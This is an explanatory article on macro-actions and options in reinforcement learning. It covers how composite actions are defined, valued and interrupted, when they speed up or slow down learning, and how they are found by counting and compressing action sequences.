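# Macro-actions in reinforcement learning: how agents discover, reuse and inherit composite actions

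## What macro-actions and options are

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In its basic form, the agent chooses one small action at each time step, such as a joystick move. A macro-action, or macro, is a fixed sequence of these actions that the agent chooses once and carries out as a unit. An option is a more flexible behaviour with its own rules for starting, acting and stopping. Researchers study both because long tasks contain parts that recur, and an agent that can choose a whole part at once has fewer choices to make and learn about.

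A primitive action is the smallest action the environment or software accepts. A composite action, such as a macro or an option, runs several primitive actions after the agent chooses it once. A decision point is a moment when the agent chooses what to do next, and composite actions make these moments less frequent.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, s, and takes an action, a. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state.

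The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. From any starting point the quantity to maximise is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after one step, r₂ the reward after two, and so on. The value of a state under a policy is the average of this sum when the agent starts there and follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same average for an agent that takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Action values obey a recursive relation, the Bellman equation:

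Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over random outcomes, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q-learning, the textbook algorithm, starts from arbitrary estimates and after each step moves the left-hand side slightly towards the right-hand side.

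### Fixed sequences and small policies

A macro is a list of primitive actions, m = (a₁, a₂, …, aₗ). The agent runs them in order without consulting the state in between, which is called open-loop execution. It makes its next decision only after aₗ.

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the standard definition of an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy π picks the primitive actions while the option runs. The termination rule β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there. Both π and β take the current state as input, so execution is closed-loop, meaning that what the agent observes along the way affects what it does.

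Primitive actions fit this definition as options that always last one step. Macros fit it too, because stringing primitives together yields an option. A macro's next action depends only on how many of its steps the agent has completed. Sutton and colleagues call an option Markov if its choices depend only on the current state, and semi-Markov if they may depend on anything that has happened since the option began. A macro is generally semi-Markov, which affects how an agent can learn about it.

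Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Before Sutton and colleagues settled on "options", they used "macro-actions", among other names, for very similar structures. "Skill" is looser still. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, notes that researchers mostly use the word informally for any behaviour that extends over time.

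### A stuck door

Suppose a robot opens doors with the macro (grasp the handle, turn it, push, step forward). This works on an ordinary door. If the door sticks in its frame, the robot still steps forward into it, because none of the macro's actions depend on whether the door moved. The robot can respond only at the next decision point, where it may restart the macro or fall back on primitive actions.

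An option for the same job might have an initiation set containing all states with a closed door within reach, and a termination rule that stops it once the door is open. Its policy grasps the handle if the hand is empty, turns it if it is held but not yet turned, and pushes if it is turned and the door is still shut. If a push fails, the handle is still turned and the door still shut, so the robot pushes again, and the number of pushes doesn't have to be set in advance. If its hand slips off, it grasps the handle again.

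Closed-loop execution also has limits, because an option can react to what the agent observes only in the ways its policy provides for. If the door is locked, this option pushes forever. A time limit would fix that, but it requires a semi-Markov option, since the current state does not include the number of pushes so far. A worse problem arises when the door needs a movement the policy does not contain. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a stuck door, where a ready-made door-opening skill may fail but an unusual push-and-jiggle would work. An agent choosing its low-level movements one by one could still find that motion.

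### What a composite action is worth

The Bellman equation above assumes that every choice lasts one step. A semi-Markov decision process, or SMDP, is a decision problem in which one choice may last several. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that any MDP together with any fixed set of options, each run to its end, forms an SMDP. They concede that this follows more or less directly from the definitions. Its use is practical: planning and learning methods that researchers had already worked out for SMDPs, along with their guarantees of convergence, apply to options at once. The Bellman equation becomes

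Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ · max Q(s′, o′) ]

The left-hand side is the value of starting option o in state s and then choosing optimally among the available options once it ends. The option lasts k primitive steps; for a macro, k is its length, while for most options it varies with chance. The terms from r₁ to γᵏ⁻¹rₖ are the rewards received while the option runs, each discounted by the number of steps before it. The state s′ is where the option stops, and the maximum is over the options o′ that the agent may start there. The factor γᵏ discounts everything after the option by its full duration, so a longer option reduces the value of what follows more. The equation reduces to the ordinary one when k = 1.

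The discounting inside an option is easy to get wrong. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a three-step macro earns rewards of 0, 0 and 10, with no rewards afterwards. By the equation, the macro is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, the same as choosing its three primitives one at a time. If a programmer instead adds up the rewards inside the macro without discounting them and applies γ only between choices, the macro is worth 10, while the separate primitives are still worth 8.1. The agent will then favour the macro even though the behaviour is identical.

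Discounting per choice instead of per time step can also make an agent prefer a slower route. With a discount factor of 0.9, a roundabout five-step macro that ends in the same reward of 10 should be worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. If discounting applies only between choices, the macro is worth the full 10, more than the direct route taken in primitive actions. This scheme is coherent, but it changes the objective by penalizing the number of decisions instead of the time taken. At least one genetic search for macros discounts this way, and in such a system an agent's preference for macros is not evidence that they help.

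Sutton and colleagues illustrate the gain from properly valued options on a grid of four rooms joined by hallway cells. A move succeeds with probability 2/3 and otherwise sends the agent in one of the other three directions. Besides the four moves, the agent has eight options, two per room, each leading from anywhere in the room to one of its hallways. In each round, the planner applies the Bellman equation to every cell. With primitive moves alone, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per round, so most cells still have their starting value of zero after two rounds. With the hallway options and a goal in a hallway, every cell has an accurate value after two rounds.

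The paper acknowledges that this is a favourable case, because the goal lies exactly where an option ends. If the goal is in the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone can never completely solve the task. With both options and primitive actions, the values are close to correct everywhere by the fourth round.

An agent restricted to a set of options can do no better than the best policy those options allow, which may fall short of the best policy overall. If the agent also keeps the primitive actions, the best attainable result is the same as without options. Composite actions can still help it find a good policy faster by reducing Klissarov and colleagues' "hundreds of primitive steps" to a handful of decisions, but a larger set of actions has drawbacks that can cancel this gain.

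### Breaking off early

So far the agent has run every option to its end, an arrangement known as call-and-return. Once it has estimates of Q, it can instead interrupt an option partway through. At every step it compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of stopping and choosing again, and it switches if stopping is worth more. Sutton and colleagues proved that, given correct values, an agent that interrupts by this rule does at least as well from every state as one that does not, and strictly better from any state where it has some chance of using the rule.

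In one example, an agent crosses a plane by way of seven landmarks. Each option takes the agent straight towards one landmark and ends when it arrives. If every option runs to completion, the best sequence takes 600 steps. If the agent can interrupt an option, it turns towards the next landmark before reaching the current one, which shortens the journey to 474 steps. The best path in primitive moves takes 425 steps, but finding it requires planning over infinitely many small movements.

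Being able to interrupt an option matters more when the environment changes independently of the agent. *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs*, by McGovern, Precup and colleagues, simulates a reconnaissance plane that must observe as many sites as possible and return before its fuel runs out, while cloud at each site comes and goes at random. Each option flies the plane to a site or back to base. A policy that could switch options mid-flight earned significantly more reward than the same policy when it had to complete each option. Both outperformed a planner that assumed the weather would stay fixed and recomputed the best tour after every change.

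An agent that may interrupt a composite action has to evaluate the state at each step, which is part of the work composite actions were meant to save. Sutton and colleagues argue that this check adds very little computation beyond what computing Q already takes. That is fair for a table of values, but much less obvious when each decision requires a tree search or a language model's chain of reasoning. Klissarov and colleagues treat the choice between frequent and rare deliberation as a trade-off between responsiveness and computation. A macro with an interruption rule is also no longer a macro in the strict sense, since whether it continues depends on the state.

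### Learning from fragments

Running options to the end also wastes experience. If an option lasts twenty steps, the SMDP version of Q-learning waits for it to finish and then updates only the option's value in the state where it started. But a Markov option's choices depend only on the current state, so it could equally have started in any of the nineteen states between the first and the last, and the same experience could be used to update its value in those states too.

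Sutton and colleagues exploit this with what they call intra-option learning. After every primitive step, the algorithm updates every option whose policy would have chosen the same action in that state, including options the agent was not running. The new estimate for each such option combines the reward just received with the discounted value of arriving in the next state with the option still under way. That arrival value is a weighted average:

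U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) · Q(s′, o) + β(s′) · max Q(s′, o′)

The update uses the option's own value at s′, weighted by the probability 1 − β(s′) that the option continues, plus the value of the best available choice, weighted by the probability β(s′) that it stops. So a robot that turns a door handle for some unrelated reason learns a little about its door-opening option. In the four rooms, the learned values of the hallway options approached the correct ones even though the agent moved at random and never selected those options. The proof of convergence covers Markov options with deterministic policies, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. In a comparison on the same rooms, McGovern and colleagues found that methods that wait for each option to end were much slower.

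Macros mostly lack this advantage. A macro's action in a given state depends on its position in the list, so an agent can't treat the middle of an execution as a new start. This makes macros semi-Markov options, and Sutton and colleagues note that an agent must complete such an option before it can evaluate it.

### From stored robot plans to options

The idea of treating a sequence of operators as one is older than modern reinforcement learning. In *Macro-Operators*, Korf (1985) traces it to a 1968 paper by Saul Amarel on the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, and its first implementation to STRIPS, the planning program of a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute.

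The STRIPS planner searched for a sequence of actions that would make a goal true, such as two boxes standing side by side. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) extended it to save finished plans for reuse. The program replaced the particular boxes and doors in a plan with variables, then stored the plan in a table recording what each step needed and achieved. A later search could use the stored plan, or just the useful part of it, as a single action. On a task of pushing three boxes together, stored plans cut planning time from about 14 minutes to under 5. Another task had an eleven-step solution, which the program found in about 9 minutes with stored plans and could not find without them. Fikes and colleagues designed the five test problems, and their order, to demonstrate the ways of reusing a plan, so the times illustrate the method better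 than they measure its usual benefit.

A second program, PLANEX, executed these early macros. After each action it compared the world with the table, and it could skip steps that had become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. In the paper's imaginary example, the robot sets out to push a box under a window, finds another box already there, and carries on with that one. The planner used the stored plan as a macro, but the way PLANEX executed it was closer to an option, because the next step depended on the current state of the world.

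Korf used macros for a different purpose, to solve puzzles in which earlier progress must be temporarily undone. In Rubik's Cube, a player who has put some pieces in place must disturb them to place the rest, so any method that solves subgoals one at a time and never undoes them fails. Korf tested four plausible measures of progress on the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 cube, and none correlated with the true distance to the solution. He instead built a table of macros. Each macro may disturb solved pieces partway through, but by its last move it has restored them and put one more piece right. For the full cube, which has about 4 × 10¹⁹ states, 238 macros are enough to solve any position without search, in about 86 moves on average. Open-loop execution has no disadvantage here because each move has a predictable effect, but stopping a macro partway can leave earlier work undone.

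Soar extended the idea from actions to reasoning. It is a general architecture for intelligent agents that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. When a Soar agent does not know what to do next, it opens a subproblem and works on it. Chunking then condenses the work that led to the answer into a rule, which fires directly in similar situations, so the agent does not have to deliberate again. This is a clear case of compilation, which turns a recurring sequence of steps into one item that the agent can use as a single action. The reverse operation, expansion, rewrites a composite action as the primitive actions it runs. Unlike a bare macro, a Soar chunk has conditions, so it applies only where the situation matches.

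Options brought these ideas into reinforcement learning, where outcomes are uncertain and the agent must learn values from experience. Options remain the common reference point. Klissarov and colleagues still base their overview on the 1999 triple, although the policy and the termination rule may now be neural networks or program code.

Newer systems also store composite actions in other forms. A latent action is a learned code or internal activation in a neural network, with no written list of steps. Agents built on language models act by calling software functions known as tools, and they can have a composite tool, which is one function that replaces several calls. They can also have skills, which are stored procedures made of executable code, written instructions or both. Only the executable part is a composite action in the strict sense, since a model following written instructions still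 chooses each step. A skill library is a stored collection of skills that later runs, or other models, can load.

### Inheritance and the word "generation"

Inheritance means that a new agent uses composite actions an earlier agent produced. Writers on inheritance use "generation" in three unrelated senses. In evolutionary search, a generation is one round in which a program scores a population of candidates, keeps the better ones and varies them, and one experiment may run for thousands of generations. In work on successive learners, it is one newly trained agent in a series, which may start with no learned knowledge except the macros it is given. In discussions of commercial language models, it is one model release, and the new model differs from its predecessor in training data, size and how it uses tools, all at once.

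## When macro-actions speed up learning and when they slow it down

A macro shortens the series of decisions that leads to a goal, but it also adds one more action to consider at every decision point. The agent learns faster if the first effect is larger, which depends on how well the macro fits the task.

### Counting the sequences

Suppose an agent has four primitive actions and its goal is 12 steps away. There are 4¹² = 16,777,216 sequences of 12 actions. If the route repeats the same three actions four times, a macro for those three actions gives the agent five actions to choose from but shortens the route to four choices, which leaves 5⁴ = 625 sequences. If exactly one sequence in each case leads to the goal, an agent choosing at random finds it once in 625 attempts on average with the macro, instead of once in about 17 million.

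If the macro never fits, the agent still needs 12 choices, but now it chooses among five actions each time. The number of possible sequences rises to 5¹² = 244,140,625, about 15 times the original.

Here, a macro of length 3 is worth having even if it fits only once. Using it replaces three choices with one, leaving ten choices and 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences, a little over half the original number. A macro of length 2 that fits once makes the search bigger, because it leaves 11 choices and about 49 million sequences. Large collections of macros are harder to justify. With 16 macros added to the four primitives, there are fewer sequences than originally only if the route takes five choices or fewer.

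This arithmetic applies to blind search. An agent that learns a table of values has an easier problem, because the 16.8 million sequences of 12 moves on an open grid end in only 169 different cells, and the values it learns for a cell don't depend on how it got there. Adding the macro as a fifth action gives this agent a quarter more action values to learn. The macro matters more because it changes where the agent goes and how quickly the agent can trace a reward back to earlier decisions.

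A planner that searches ahead through a model of the environment is closer to the counting example. If it can also predict the overall result of each macro, it can look 12 steps ahead with four predictions. Klissarov and colleagues point out that making fewer predictions reduces accumulated error as well as computation, since each prediction from an imperfect model adds some error.

### Finding the reward and passing back credit

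In *Roles of Macro-Actions in Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*, McGovern, Sutton and Fagg (1997) measured the effects of macros on exploration and on credit assignment separately. Their agent moved around an empty square grid and earned a reward only at the goal. It could move one cell up, down, left or right, or choose a macro that kept it moving in one of those directions until it reached a wall. (These macros were strictly options, because they stopped in response to the wall.) The agent with macros learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when the goal was in the top row, but more slowly when the goal was in the centre.

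To isolate the effect of exploration, McGovern and colleagues let the agent move at random on a grid with no goal. With single moves, it visited all cells about equally often, but with macros it spent most of its time along the edges. It would therefore come across a goal in the top row more often, but the difference was too small to explain how much faster it had learned with macros.

Two algorithms learned from the same random walk, which separated the effect of macros on credit assignment from their effect on exploration. After the walk had reached the goal three times, the algorithm that updated the values of macros had a complete route from the start, with one macro leading to the upper left corner and another from there to the goal. Ordinary Q-learning had non-zero values in only three cells, because its updates pass value back one step at a time, while a macro's update passes value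 directly from the cell where the macro ended to the cell where it began.

*Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (1998), a follow-up by McGovern and Sutton, extended the measurements to a simulated robot. Again both effects were significant, and the effect on credit was larger. The study also compared macros with eligibility traces, a technique that uses each new piece of information to update many recently visited states at once. The agent's values converged to the correct ones sooner with traces, but it learned the best policy sooner with macros. An agent can learn the best policy before its values are correct because it only needs to rank its actions correctly.

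How much composite actions extend exploration depends on the body the agent controls. In *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs*, McGovern and colleagues simulated a robot searching for food in two rooms joined by a door. One option turned the robot towards the door, and another drove it forward until it met a wall. During 100,000 random steps, the robot crossed between the rooms and reached high speeds more often when it had these options. Random primitive actions rarely push a robot with inertia in one direction long enough for it to travel far.

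### Options that keep the agent from its goal

The wall macros slowed learning when the goal was in the centre because they carried the agent away from it. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, found a severe case of this in a four-room grid like the one Sutton and colleagues had used to demonstrate options. The agent starts in the upper left room and earns a reward of 1 at a goal near the lower right corner. It has four options, each of which takes the best route to one of the doorways. Jong and colleagues varied when and where the agent could use these options, and averaged each result over 50 runs.

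An agent that could use the options everywhere from the start learned more slowly than one that had no options. Until the agent with options first finds the goal, all its value estimates are zero, so it wanders at random. Each time it picks an option, it ends up in a doorway at least five steps from the goal, and it then needs at least five primitives in a row to get there. With four primitives and four options to choose from, the chance that five choices in a row are all primitives is 1 in 32, and those five moves must also lead the right way. The chance shrinks exponentially as the distance grows.

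A second agent received the same options only after 20 episodes, when it had partly learned which states were valuable, and it quickly reached the best policy. A third had the options from the start but could not begin one in the room with the goal. It also learned faster than Q-learning. Both agents succeeded because the researchers had restricted when or where they could use options, although programmers usually want a subroutine to be as general as possible. The third agent's restriction also depended on knowing which room the goal was in.

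Jong and colleagues also tried a standard remedy for poor exploration, which is to start with value estimates at least as high as any true value. Untried actions then look attractive, so the agent keeps trying each one until experience lowers its estimate. The options no longer trapped the agent, but they no longer helped it either. Agents with and without options learned at the same rate, even when one option led straight to the goal from anywhere. Before settling on that option, the agent has to learn that none of the alternatives, including all the primitive actions, is better.

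Another experiment by Jong and colleagues suggests that some of the published gains from options may have come from experience replay, a technique, now standard in reinforcement learning, that stores past experience and applies the learning update to it again. Researchers who proposed ways to discover options often used replay to train them. In the experiment, one agent received four doorway options after 20 episodes and trained them by replay. A second agent created no options but replayed its stored experience with the same number of updates. Both improved on plain Q-learning by the same amount.

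### Taking the primitive actions away

Composite actions can also replace primitives instead of adding to them. Jong and colleagues built an agent that had only the doorway options outside the goal's room and only primitive actions inside it. It learned very quickly because it could ignore most of the grid. Its options always ended in one of four doorways and its primitive actions in one of 24 cells, while an agent that could use primitives everywhere could end up in any of 104 states. When the researchers allowed both kinds of action in the goal's room, the options again carried the agent away from the goal.

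Planning follows a similar pattern. *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions*, by Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, proposes planning with macros alone, which greatly reduces the number of states. Jong and colleagues report that the same work found planning with both macros and primitives could take much longer than planning with primitives alone if the planner started from optimistic values.

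Removing primitives can prevent the agent from following the best policy, or even from reaching the goal. Suppose an agent on an open grid loses its four single moves and keeps four macros, each of which moves it three cells in one direction. It can reach a goal 12 cells to the right in four choices, and there are only 4⁴ = 256 sequences of that length to search. But it can now stop on only one cell in nine, so it can never stop on a goal 13 cells away. Jong's fast agent avoided this problem because it kept the primitives in the one room where it needed them, but again the researchers had specified which room that was.

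### The utility problem

A stored macro can also slow an agent down by taking up computation. In planning programs such as STRIPS, a macro has conditions, and the program must check whether they match the current situation. It pays for this check at every decision, including the many where the macro turns out not to apply. Steven Minton, who studied planning programs that learn, described this in the 1980s as the utility problem. The net benefit of a macro per decision is

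utility = (average saving when used × frequency of use) − average cost of matching

If a macro saves 50 milliseconds of search when it applies and takes one millisecond to check, it must apply in more than one decision in 50 to be worth keeping. A thousand such macros add a second to every decision, even if the program uses only one of them or none. A program that keeps every macro it finds can therefore become slower as it learns, so it needs a way to discard macros that take more time to check than they save. Sutton and colleagues call this the macro-utility problem, and the options framework leaves it unsolved.

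In a small table of values, an extra option adds only one comparison per decision. The time spent checking which composite actions apply becomes important again when there are thousands of them, or when a single check takes a lot of computation.

### Where the benefit comes from in simulated robots

Later agents used neural networks and solved tasks much harder than grid worlds, often with a hierarchy in which a higher-level policy directs a lower-level one. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, examined why such hierarchies worked. In their four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside or push a block to a target. Every ten steps, the higher-level policy chose either a position for the robot to reach or one of several lower-level policies to follow. The hierarchical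 agents did well on tasks where agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

The researchers considered two properties of the higher-level choices. They last longer than primitive actions, and they are more meaningful, since "go to this position" relates more directly to the task than the torque on a joint does. Either property might help the agent explore or learn from the data it has collected.

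To separate exploration from learning, Nachum and colleagues trained an ordinary agent alongside the best hierarchical one and took 30% of the ordinary agent's training data from the hierarchical agent's experience. The ordinary agent chose joint torques directly, so higher-level actions could not make its learning easier. It still performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. To do so, it needed multi-step rewards, where each update uses the rewards from several steps (three worked best) before relying on the agent's own estimate of what would follow. An ordinary agent that used multi-step rewards without the hierarchical agent's experience still failed.

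Nachum and colleagues then replaced the hierarchy with two simpler ways of exploring. The first alternated between an agent that pursued the reward and one that walked to random positions, with each acting for several steps at a time. The second switched at random among five agents that all pursued the reward. Each matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. The researchers concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration.

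*Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* had found that macro-actions affected the passing back of credit more than exploration, but the difference from the 2019 experiments probably comes from the tasks. On a small empty grid, a random walk soon reaches the goal, and the slow part is spreading that information to other cells. A robot that applies random torques to its joints hardly leaves its starting area, so it takes a long time to find the reward at all. The ordinary agents in the 2019 experiments could also use multi-step rewards to pass credit back over several steps without composite actions.

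Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion rests on a small set of tasks and only on hierarchies that choose at fixed intervals. Each agent learned one task, so they did not measure whether an agent could reuse its lower-level behaviour on a new task, where hierarchy may have a different advantage.

Klissarov and colleagues cite a theoretical paper, *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Zheng Wen and colleagues (2020), for the conclusion that an agent with a suitable hierarchy can learn or plan more efficiently, and that the gain depends on the structure of the problem that the hierarchy exploits. This result assumes that the agent already has the hierarchy.

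### Committing while learning, reconsidering afterwards

If committing to an option mainly helps exploration, an agent may do better to stop committing once it has learned. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) distinguish two losses from commitment when the set of options stays the same. First, an agent that must finish each option cannot switch when another becomes better. Sutton and colleagues' interruption rule addresses this loss. Second, the agent may have learned the wrong preferences among its options, because it learned them assuming that every option would run to its end.

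In their grid-world example, each step costs 1, so a return of −8 means that the agent takes eight steps on average.

| What the agent trained for | Runs each option to its end | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Running options to the end | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

An agent trained to finish each option takes one fewer step if it is then allowed to switch options at any time. Retraining it with switching allowed saves three more steps. But an agent trained to reconsider at every step does worst of all if it then has to finish each option, because it picks options that are worth starting but not finishing.

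Liu and Jing prove that the four returns always come in this order, from −8 down to −14, though some may be equal. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the task has at least some fixed chance of ending at every step. The options stay fixed, and the policy that chooses among them is optimal for the way it was trained. With more than two levels of hierarchy, choosing at every step is sure to help only if everything a lower-level task can call on is also available to the top-level task. Liu and Jing give a counterexample in which this condition fails and choosing at every step makes the result worse. The theorem compares ways of using a given set of options, so it does not settle whether the agent should have options at all.

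They also tested learned options in the four rooms. In one setting the agent had eight options, and a third of its moves were replaced by a random step to a neighbouring cell. It needed 28.9 steps on average when it ran each option to its end, and 23.4 when it chose again at every step. An agent that had also been trained for choosing at every step needed 16.8, although it still ran its options to the end while collecting experience. Agents that chose again at every step from the start of training did worse. On a simulated running robot, a related change to the later part of training raised the average return by 7.4% with eight options and 0.5% with two, but both gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

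### The cost of discovery

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the composite actions or told the agent where they should lead. McGovern and colleagues wrote the wall macros by hand, and Jong and colleagues told their agents where the doorways were. An agent that has to find its own composite actions needs extra experience and computation to do so. Jong and colleagues note that the fastest agent in their environment gained by never exploring three of the four rooms thoroughly. An agent could hardly discover that it can skip those rooms without exploring them first, and by then skipping them would save little. They suggest that a useful option has to generalise. For example, an agent that has explored several empty rooms might learn to pass straight through the next one.

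Klissarov and colleagues describe a trade-off among performance, data and computation. A hierarchical agent typically gives up some reward to learn from less experience. It can save computation by planning over a few long actions, but it uses some to choose among them and more to find them. They warn that discovering the structure of a problem can take more data and computation than solving the problem directly.

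Finding options is more worthwhile when the agent will face many related tasks. If finding a set of options takes as much experience as 1,000 episodes of ordinary learning, and the options save 50 episodes on each later task, the agent makes up for that experience after 20 tasks. Klissarov and colleagues add that existing knowledge, such as recorded behaviour or a pretrained language model, can reduce the experience needed at the start, because the agent has to discover less of the structure through trial and error.

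## Finding macro-actions by counting and compressing action sequences

An agent's past behaviour is a cheap source of macros. If a sequence of actions recurs in the record of what the agent has done, it may be worth storing as a single action. Searching the record requires no further interaction with the environment, and the quickest methods finish in seconds. Most of them follow the same procedure:

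1. Record trajectories, which are the sequences of states, actions and rewards from each run. Many methods use only the actions.
2. Find subsequences of actions that recur.
3. Score each one, usually by how often it occurs and sometimes by its length or estimated value.
4. Discard near-duplicates, because every macro adds a choice at each decision point.
5. Add the survivors to the agent's action set, then continue training or start on a new task.

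A genetic search over macros takes far more computation than counting, because it tests candidate sequences by training agents with them. Counting avoids these tests by relying on the assumption that an agent will benefit from reusing sequences it has used often.

### Merging pairs of actions

Byte-pair encoding is a file-compression method from 1994. Developers of language models now use it to split text into tokens, and the same merging can be applied to an agent's moves or tool calls. The algorithm finds the most common pair of neighbouring symbols, replaces every occurrence of the pair with a new symbol, and repeats. Suppose an agent on a grid has recorded nine moves, where R is right, U is up and D is down:

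| Step | Sequence | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | R R U R R U R R D | 9 |
| Merge R R into M1 | M1 U M1 U M1 D | 6 |
| Merge M1 U into M2 | M2 M2 M1 D | 4 |

The pair R R occurs three times, more often than any other, so the algorithm first merges it into a new symbol, M1. In the shortened sequence, M1 U and U M1 each occur twice, and the choice between them is arbitrary. After the algorithm merges M1 U into M2, it stops because no pair occurs more than once. Expanded into primitive actions, M1 is R R and M2 is R R U.

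Merging U M1 instead would also have left four symbols, but the longer macro would have been U R R. Both macros compress the sequence equally well, but they may not be equally useful to the agent. At the start of another staircase of the same shape, the agent could use R R U immediately but would have to move right twice before it could use U R R.

With these two macros, the agent can repeat the route in four choices instead of nine. But it had to take the route to record it, so the macros save effort only if R R or R R U also occurs in routes it hasn't learned yet.

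### Counting while the agent is still learning

*Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Randlov, 1998) builds macros from primitive actions during training. The method strengthens the agent's tendency to perform action b after action a if that pattern has earned a reward, so it uses reward as well as frequency. It cut learning time by about half on a bicycle task and a race-track task, and by a factor of five on one of several grid worlds. It did not work on the car-on-the-hill task, in which a car with a weak engine must build up momentum to reach the top.

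Durugkar, Dernbach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Macro-Actions*, applied counting to Atari 2600 games. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values from screen images. The agent had as many macros as primitive actions, and each macro was three or five steps long. The program chose macros by counting every sequence of that length in recent play and accepting the most frequent, skipping any too similar to a macro it already had.

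The program measured similarity by the longest common subsequence, the longest series of actions that appears in both macros in the same order, with gaps allowed. The researchers let macros overlap by up to 80%. This filter has no effect on three-step macros, because two different ones can share at most two actions, or 67%. In the grid example, R R U, R U R and U R R each occur twice, and the filter would keep all three even though they are the same staircase starting at different points.

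The program recounted action sequences after 6, 13, 25 and 50 million frames and replaced the old macros each time, so early habits did not stay in the action set. But each replacement assigned new sequences to some of the network's outputs, and the agent had to relearn the values of those outputs. Scores tended to drop after each change, and the researchers left increasingly long gaps between changes to give the agent time to recover.

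Durugkar and colleagues compared the scores of agents using macros after 50 million frames to those of an ordinary DQN after 100 million. In six of seven games, at least one type of macro gave a higher score than the DQN. In the racing game Enduro, frequent five-step macros averaged 605 points, against 458 for the DQN. In Space Invaders and Qbert, the best improvement was about 1%, far less than the variation between measurements. All the macros lowered the score in Breakout, which requires fine control.

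Durugkar and colleagues also tried macros that simply repeated one action three or five times. Frequent three-step macros outscored three-step repetition in five games, but in three of these the difference was well within the variation. The researchers remark that choosing macros by frequency made little difference. Boxing was an exception, where the agent learned to move in, punch and back away. Macros made of random actions did significantly worse than either kind, so counting was better than chance but often not much better than repeating one action.

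In *Reinforcement Learning with Structured Hierarchical Grammar Representations of Actions*, Christodoulou, Lange and colleagues (2019) were more selective about which behaviour to count. The agent periodically played an episode without random exploration, and the program searched only the best of these episodes for macros. It inferred a grammar, a set of rules in which one symbol stands for a sequence of others. Sequitur, a standard algorithm for inferring grammars, creates a rule whenever a subsequence repeats, and on the nine moves above it finds the same two macros as byte-pair encoding. The researchers used a stricter test, creating a rule only if it reduced the total information needed to encode the sequence.

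The macros ranged from two actions to more than 100. One from the shooting game Beam Rider moves down and to the right four times, shoots four times, then repeats the whole sequence. Each macro starts with the network weights of its first primitive action, which gives the agent a reasonable initial estimate of the macro's value.

Over 350,000 steps of training, macros improved an updated version of DQN in all eight games tested, with a median gain of 31%. The researchers also tested soft actor-critic (SAC), which seeks reward while keeping its choices varied. After 100,000 steps, macros had improved SAC in 19 of 20 games, with a median gain of 96%. These percentages are inflated because plain SAC had learned so little by then that it scored below random play in seven of the 20 games. The largest gain, 3,756% in Enduro, was a rise from only 0.8 to 30.1.

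Much of the improvement also depended on how the agent stored its experience. When it ran a macro, it stored the experience both as one macro and as separate primitive actions. When a series of primitive actions matched a macro, it also stored them as that macro. In one example, four choices produced nine stored experiences. Without this technique, the agent with macros did no better on Qbert than the agent without them. Jong and colleagues had likewise found that replaying experience could account for a gain credited to options.

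The agent could also abandon a macro. At each step it compared the value of the macro's next action with that of the best primitive action, and it stopped if the shortfall was unusually large. In the game Assault, the best agent chose moves that averaged 127 actions but carried out about eight actions of each. Across all the games, the chosen moves averaged 20.0 actions, and the agent carried out an average of 6.9. Because the agent cut its longest macros short, these results are weak evidence for long open-loop sequences.

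### Counting on solved tasks and demonstrations

Garcia, da Silva and Thomas (2017), in *A Compression-Inspired Framework for Macro Discovery*, extracted macros from agents that had already learned a few tasks well, then tested the macros on related tasks that the agents had not seen. They generated candidate macros with LZW, a compression algorithm that reads a sequence from left to right and stores each stretch it has not stored before. From R R U R R U R R D, their version stores R R, U R, R U and R R D, although R R D occurs only once. The method then ranks the many candidates by value and filters them for diversity.

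The value of a macro is its average action value over the training tasks and the states that the learned policies visit. Garcia and colleagues calculate it from the values of the primitive actions and a model of how actions change the state, without training a new agent for each macro. If the policy is optimal, no macro can have a higher value than the best primitive action in the same state. A high value therefore means that the agent loses little reward by committing to the macro, not that the macro will speed up learning.

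To filter for diversity, the program estimates how each macro changes the agent's position or other state variables. It goes down the ranking and accepts a macro only if its effect differs enough from that of every action already in the set. On an open grid, for example, R U and U R lead to the same cell, so this filter would keep only one of them.

Both filters helped in a test on ten mazes. Adding all 500 candidates to the four primitive actions made learning much worse. The 20 macros with the highest values did better than 20 chosen at random, but they were too similar to one another to be generally useful. The set that also passed the diversity filter did substantially better.

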